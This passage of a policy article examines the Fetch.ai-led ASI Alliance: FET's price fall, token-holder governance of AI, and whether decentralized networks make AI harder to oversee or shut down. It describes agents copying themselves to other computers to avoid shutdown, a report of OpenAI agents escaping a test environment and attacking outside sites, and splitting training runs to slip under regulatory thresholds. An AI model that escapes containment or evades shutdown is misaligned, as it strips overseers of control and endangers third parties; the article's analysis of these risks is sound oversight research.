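The July price follows from Bubblemaps' estimate that the 286 million newly converted FET was worth $191 million. The September price comes from that month's theft. According to Toon, the hacker sold the 8.7 million stolen FET for about $1.2 million. The sale pushed the price down by about 5%, so FET was probably trading slightly higher just before it.

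FET fell by $3.21 between its peak and October 2025, and $2.80 of that, or 87%, came before the conversion. Tsentsura suspects causes specific to the project, because FET did much worse than two other AI tokens, Render and Bittensor's TAO, which lost about 63% and 50%. He may be right, but his account relies on the wrong year for the conversion. With the correct date, Ocean's treasury can't explain most of the fall.

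The treasury's sales may explain some of the later decline, from 67 cents to 26. The plaintiffs say sales of more than a tenth of the circulating supply pushed the price down. But $120 million spread over the 105 days from 1 July to 14 October is about $1.1 million a day. Tsentsura says traders typically exchanged $100 million to $300 million of FET daily. If that was still true in 2025, the treasury's sales made up about 1% of trading or less. Large sales on a few days could have lowered the price more, and so could traders' fear of further sales.

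Some of the demand for FET also has little to do with AI agents. In June 2025, Interactive Strength, a fitness equipment maker, announced a $500 million facility for holding FET as a company reserve, which Hayes counts as significant backing. At the 1 July price, $500 million would have bought about 750 million FET, more than a quarter of the supply. A company that holds FET in reserve is betting on its price and has no need to use Fetch.ai's network, so its purchases could make FET look successful even if travellers never used the token to book hotels.

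Sheikh agrees with some of the criticism of crypto hype. In 2025, he called DAOs run by AI agents an overhyped story for raising funds, and said crypto needed substance more than memecoins, tokens people trade as jokes or gambles. These views are consistent with his modest claims about agents, but harder to reconcile with his chairing a group that named itself after superintelligence.

The best evidence in Sheikh's favor is that the alliance kept working. It opened its developers' network for ASI:Chain a month after Ocean left, when FET had already lost more than 90% of its value. People who cared only about the token would probably have moved on to a newer project. This makes the crudest version of the charge unlikely, but it doesn't settle the question of motive, because they may still have hoped that the price would recover.

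### Token holders and the control of AI

Goertzel wants token holders' votes to guard against malicious changes to AI. The Ocean dispute didn't test that idea directly, because it was a fight among founders over money, and nobody asked token holders to decide anything about an AI system. Token holders can judge well which AI models to release even if the founders mismanage a treasury or fall out over one.

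But a vote has little force if the people with the keys can ignore it or never call it. A smart contract can solve this for a treasury by holding the tokens and releasing them only after a vote, which is roughly what the plaintiffs say Ocean promised. It can't do the same for a language model on ordinary servers, because whoever runs the servers chooses which version to run, and the contract can't force them to switch it off.

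Because the blockchain recorded the treasury's transfers, outsiders could follow 286 million FET from wallet to wallet, which they could not have done with a private company's bank account. But the public argument began more than three months after the first transfers, by which time most of the tokens had gone to an exchange or a trading firm. An operator who secretly altered a model off-chain might leave no public trail.

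In votes like these, voting power normally depends on how many tokens a person or group holds. If every FET had one vote, the Ocean treasury's 286 million would have been 10.9% of the total. If only 30% of tokens took part, the same holding would have been 36% of the votes cast, enough to decide many close votes. Because FET trades on exchanges, anyone with enough money can buy influence without knowing anything about AI. Many holders also want the price to rise, which could tempt them to approve a risky but exciting release.

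None of this proves that token holders can't govern AI. The alliance's founding plan didn't guarantee them a vote on whether to release a model, but the alliance could still hold one on a model the founders want to release. If token holders voted no and the operators obeyed, that would be some evidence that token holders can govern AI.

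## Whether decentralization makes AI harder to oversee

A vote to withdraw an AI model matters only if somebody can then stop the model, and on a decentralized network perhaps nobody can. Safety researchers mostly discuss this problem in general terms, and their main papers are not about Sheikh or the ASI Alliance. The most direct challenge came from Liron Shapira, who campaigns on the risk that superintelligence could kill everyone. He debated Goertzel on his podcast, *Doom Debates!*, in an episode that Play Podcasts dates to 19 May 2026. They spent about 16 of its 123 minutes on SingularityNET, the alliance and the token.

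Researchers worry that decentralized training could let someone build a powerful model without any government noticing. They also worry that an agent deployed on an open network could do harm and nobody could identify, correct or stop it.

### Training that governments can't see

Compute governance means overseeing AI by tracking or limiting the chips and data centers used to train it. It looks practical because a frontier training run needs so much hardware that few companies can afford one and it is hard to hide. By 2025, the largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025).

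People often confuse distributed training with decentralized training. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several data centers and stays in charge, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many parties contribute chips and no central body coordinates them.

Both could help a developer avoid legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act of 2024, for example, set one at 10²⁵ operations of training compute. A developer planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ could divide it among ten cloud companies, and each would see only a job of 3 × 10²⁴. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring". It used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly, but the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 did so only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies might still spot a divided run from its data traffic, though they would probably have to share information about their customers.

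Covenant-72B, at 4.8 × 10²³ operations, used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. If decentralized runs grow by 20-fold a year, or by only fivefold, the time needed to reach it is:

ln(10²⁵ / 4.8 × 10²³) / ln(20) ≈ 1.0 year

ln(10²⁵ / 4.8 × 10²³) / ln(5) ≈ 1.9 years

A training run over the internet could be large enough to concern regulators by 2027 or early 2028, well before such runs could catch up with the frontier.

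Kryś and colleagues also worry that decentralized models would be hard to shut down. Even after a company publishes a model's parameters, running it on a large scale takes expensive chips, and a government can approach whoever owns them. On a true peer-to-peer network, the participants would coordinate directly and carry on when any one of them left. No training network had achieved this in 2025. Covenant-72B's training didn't either, since a known company developed the model and the participants exchanged their work through Cloudflare.

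They expect the big companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method that comes out of the networks, and they think export controls on chips will still matter. They take no position on whether decentralized AI is good overall. They say governments may not need to intervene if it stays far behind the frontier and defenses improve.

Two specialists in compute governance, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, think the fears are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could follow those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already know who rents large amounts of computing power from them.

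This argument is convincing for a company like Google that spreads a training run over several sites, which is mainly what the article means by decentralized training. It applies much less to strangers pooling chips for a token. For that case, Transformer quotes Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, who thought the internet was too slow and unreliable for frontier training. Epoch AI has since concluded that slow connections probably won't prevent such training, so the main remaining reassurance is that these networks have about a thousand times less computing power than it needs.

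Reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder. Copies of a model attempt many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favor what worked. The copies can work for long periods without exchanging anything. INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralized run of this kind that Epoch AI had found by late 2025, used more than 800 machines, and generating the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. Epoch AI also notes that rules enforced through large data centers can't cover models small enough to train over the internet.

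The worry about deployment applies directly to Sheikh, because he wants to build an open network of agents. His plans have little to do with the worry about training. He expects a few large companies to train the foundation models, and the chips that ASI:Cloud rents out come from CUDOS, a known supplier that a government could question.

### Resilience and the off switch

In a September 2024 interview with Cointelegraph, Sheikh praised decentralized networks for continuing to run when one of their computers fails. He conceded that the lack of "centralized oversight" makes standards harder to enforce.

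If several independent operators each run a copy of an agent, it stops only when every copy is down, whether because of faults or a court order. Adding operators reduces the chance of an accidental stop much faster than the chance that an order to stop succeeds. Suppose that each operator is offline by accident 5% of the time and has a 95% chance of obeying an order to stop. With n operators, the chances that all the copies are down are 0.05ⁿ for accidents and 0.95ⁿ for an order.

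| Independent operators | All down by accident | All obey an order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 86% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 60% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.6% |

Three operators already give the agent nearly all the protection against accidents it could need, and an order to shut it down would still usually work. Adding another 97 mainly makes it harder to shut the agent down by order. The percentages behind this comparison are invented, and real operators are less independent than it assumes, because one software bug can bring down every copy and one country's courts may have power over most of the operators. Still, Sheikh could have most of the resilience he praises without making shutdown much harder. A large company can also get that resilience by running several data centers under one management.

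Some people want a service that doesn't comply with government orders, because it can protect a government's critics from censorship. But the same service also wouldn't comply with a justified order to stop a fraud.

Programs on a blockchain are an extreme case of software that is hard to oversee. In 2016, people could halt The DAO, a program on Ethereum, only by making a disputed change to the whole network, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026).

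Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that an AI agent with cryptocurrency is harder to trace and stop than one with a bank account, and that its mistakes are harder to reverse. Banks identify their customers and can freeze their money, whereas a blockchain address requires no name and payments are normally final. In one case they cite, an agent trying to tip someone $100 sent tokens worth $450,000.

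Marino and Juels acknowledge that real blockchains are easier to police than this suggests. People usually go through an exchange to turn tokens into ordinary money, and exchanges can check identities. Companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, can freeze them. Marino and Juels want to add spending limits and wallets that need a human's signature. The existing controls have gaps, since the hacker who stole FET in September was able to sell it.

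### Reputation comes too late

Sheikh hopes that an agent's past transactions will serve as its reputation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on combining the two technologies, explains why this isn't enough. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm. An ordinary platform can then suspend it or reverse a fraudulent payment, but on a fully decentralized network nobody has that power, and the agent's owner may be anonymous.

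Public registries have a similar weakness. They can preserve an agent's description of its own abilities without ensuring that it is accurate. Having someone trustworthy check it would help users but also bring back the central authority the network was supposed to avoid. The survey suggests automatic limits instead, such as spending caps and "circuit breakers" that suspend an agent's permissions when it behaves strangely.

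Juels is also an editor of the survey, so it isn't fully independent of his paper with Marino. But many of its contributors build or study blockchains for a living, and they have little reason to exaggerate the problems.

The survey's most alarming prospect is an agent that nobody can shut down. Even if an agent owns a crypto wallet, whoever runs its server can still switch it off, so it would have to copy itself onto other computers to avoid being shut down. In tests cited by Allen and colleagues, models managed many of the steps but couldn't complete the whole process, and identity checks were a particular obstacle. A network that rented out computing without checking customers' identities would remove that obstacle.

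### The case against central control

A company that controls its model can decide not to release it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Governments also know which companies to contact. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters named six companies that had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

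When CoinDesk asked Sheikh in 2024 for AI's biggest risk, he named corporate control and the exclusion of everyone else. OpenAI's decision supports him in one way, because OpenAI set the standards itself and could have released the model anyway. The six companies' promises to the White House are also voluntary. A company with an off switch can use it against a competitor or a customer it dislikes, and a government can pressure the company to use it.

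Some leaders of those companies share his discomfort. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When asked who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said no one had. But Amodei called for regulation, which is easier when companies run the AI systems.

Central control can also fail. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that escaped a closed test environment and attacked other organizations' sites. Even one of the world's best-funded AI companies couldn't contain its own agents, so it would be unfair to compare Sheikh's network with a company that always can.

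*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) makes a broader case for openness. It warns that large differences in power have historically led to violence and subservience, and that safety rules could create such a difference by reserving the best AI for a few. It proposes regulating risky uses instead and letting many people study the models, since outsiders often find threats that insiders miss, as in computer security. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, also rejects relying on one supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*, he wants open access to models, distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and international oversight.

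These are good reasons to spread power over AI among more people, but they don't justify leaving no one able to stop a harmful agent. Democracies divide power among courts, parliaments and voters, and a court can still order a company to stop what it is doing.

Goertzel's answer is to make agents that rarely need stopping. He told IT Brief UK that safety measures should not only block harm but also "teach the system why harm matters". If that worked, the missing off switch would matter less, but a network open to everyone also admits agents from people who never tried to teach them this.

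In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, Gharbawi challenges the usual assumption that AGI will arrive as a single, centralized and identifiable system. This raises a further problem for people who would rely on controlling a few big companies. If AGI could instead emerge from many agents working together, inspectors might approve every model and still miss it. Inspectors would then need to watch Sheikh's network as a whole, even if each agent on it seemed harmless.

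### What public records can prove

Crypto developers also have tools that could make oversight easier. Roberts describes a project led by Tricia Wang of the Advanced AI Society, a group with many members from crypto. Under its "proof of control" standard, an agent would have to prove that it was authorized to act, and it couldn't falsify its logs. Wang thinks humans can't approve trillions of transactions one by one, so machines must do most of the checking. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier is on the group's advisory board, and the Linux Foundation, a long-established supporter of open-source software, hosts the first version of the standard.

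Cryptographic tools could help investigators trace an agent, but someone still has to decide what the agent is allowed to do, and an authorized action can be harmful. The tools would also work on agents from OpenAI or Google, so they are a much stronger argument for using cryptography in AI than for decentralizing it.

Allen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their survey. They find cryptographic tools useful for securing the systems around a model. For instance, a developer can publish a digital fingerprint of a model so that users can check that nobody has altered their copy. But they say decentralization doesn't in itself improve the training and filters that developers use to make a model behave well.

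A blockchain entry records what somebody said about a model's training data but doesn't prove that it was true. This weakens Sheikh's claim that a regulator could look at an open network and see whose data went into a model. Even a complete and accurate list of the data wouldn't reveal how the model will behave, because that also depends on how the developer trained it. There is also no generally reliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone planted during training.

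His other claim, that a regulator could see which agent took which action, is more plausible, although the audit of Agentverse in early 2026 found no permanent record of agents' actions. Goertzel's plan to have token holders vote has a bigger technical gap. The survey suggests that developers could put down a deposit and lose it if they failed to prove they had trained a model as the voters decided, but nobody can yet produce such proofs for the most advanced models.

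### Fetch.ai's own off switch

Fetch.ai's services are centralized enough that much of the worry about unstoppable agents doesn't yet apply. Fetch.ai can switch off any agent that Agentverse hosts. If an agent runs on its owner's server, Fetch.ai can still leave it out of Agentverse's search results and stop ASI:One from sending it requests. The agent might stay in the Almanac until its registration expired, and people who knew its address could still reach it, but most potential users would never find it.

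Since the alliance's members remain separate organizations, a regulator would have to deal with Fetch.ai about agents and CUDOS about chips. The token also depends on central companies. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 260*, Goertzel blamed the delay in renaming FET on needing the big exchanges to agree.

Fetch.ai can remove a harmful agent, but it can also remove a competitor's, and Sheikh objects to any company having that kind of power. If he gives it up, his 2024 concession about enforcing standards will fully apply to his own network.

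A compromise may be possible. The writer Alex Chalmers argues that decentralization works only within a framework that sets limits and can step in when something goes wrong, as summarized by Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. For Fetch.ai, that could mean publishing its rules for suspending agents, recording every suspension on the blockchain and letting an outside body hear appeals. The company could still suspend agents, and anyone could see when it had done so.
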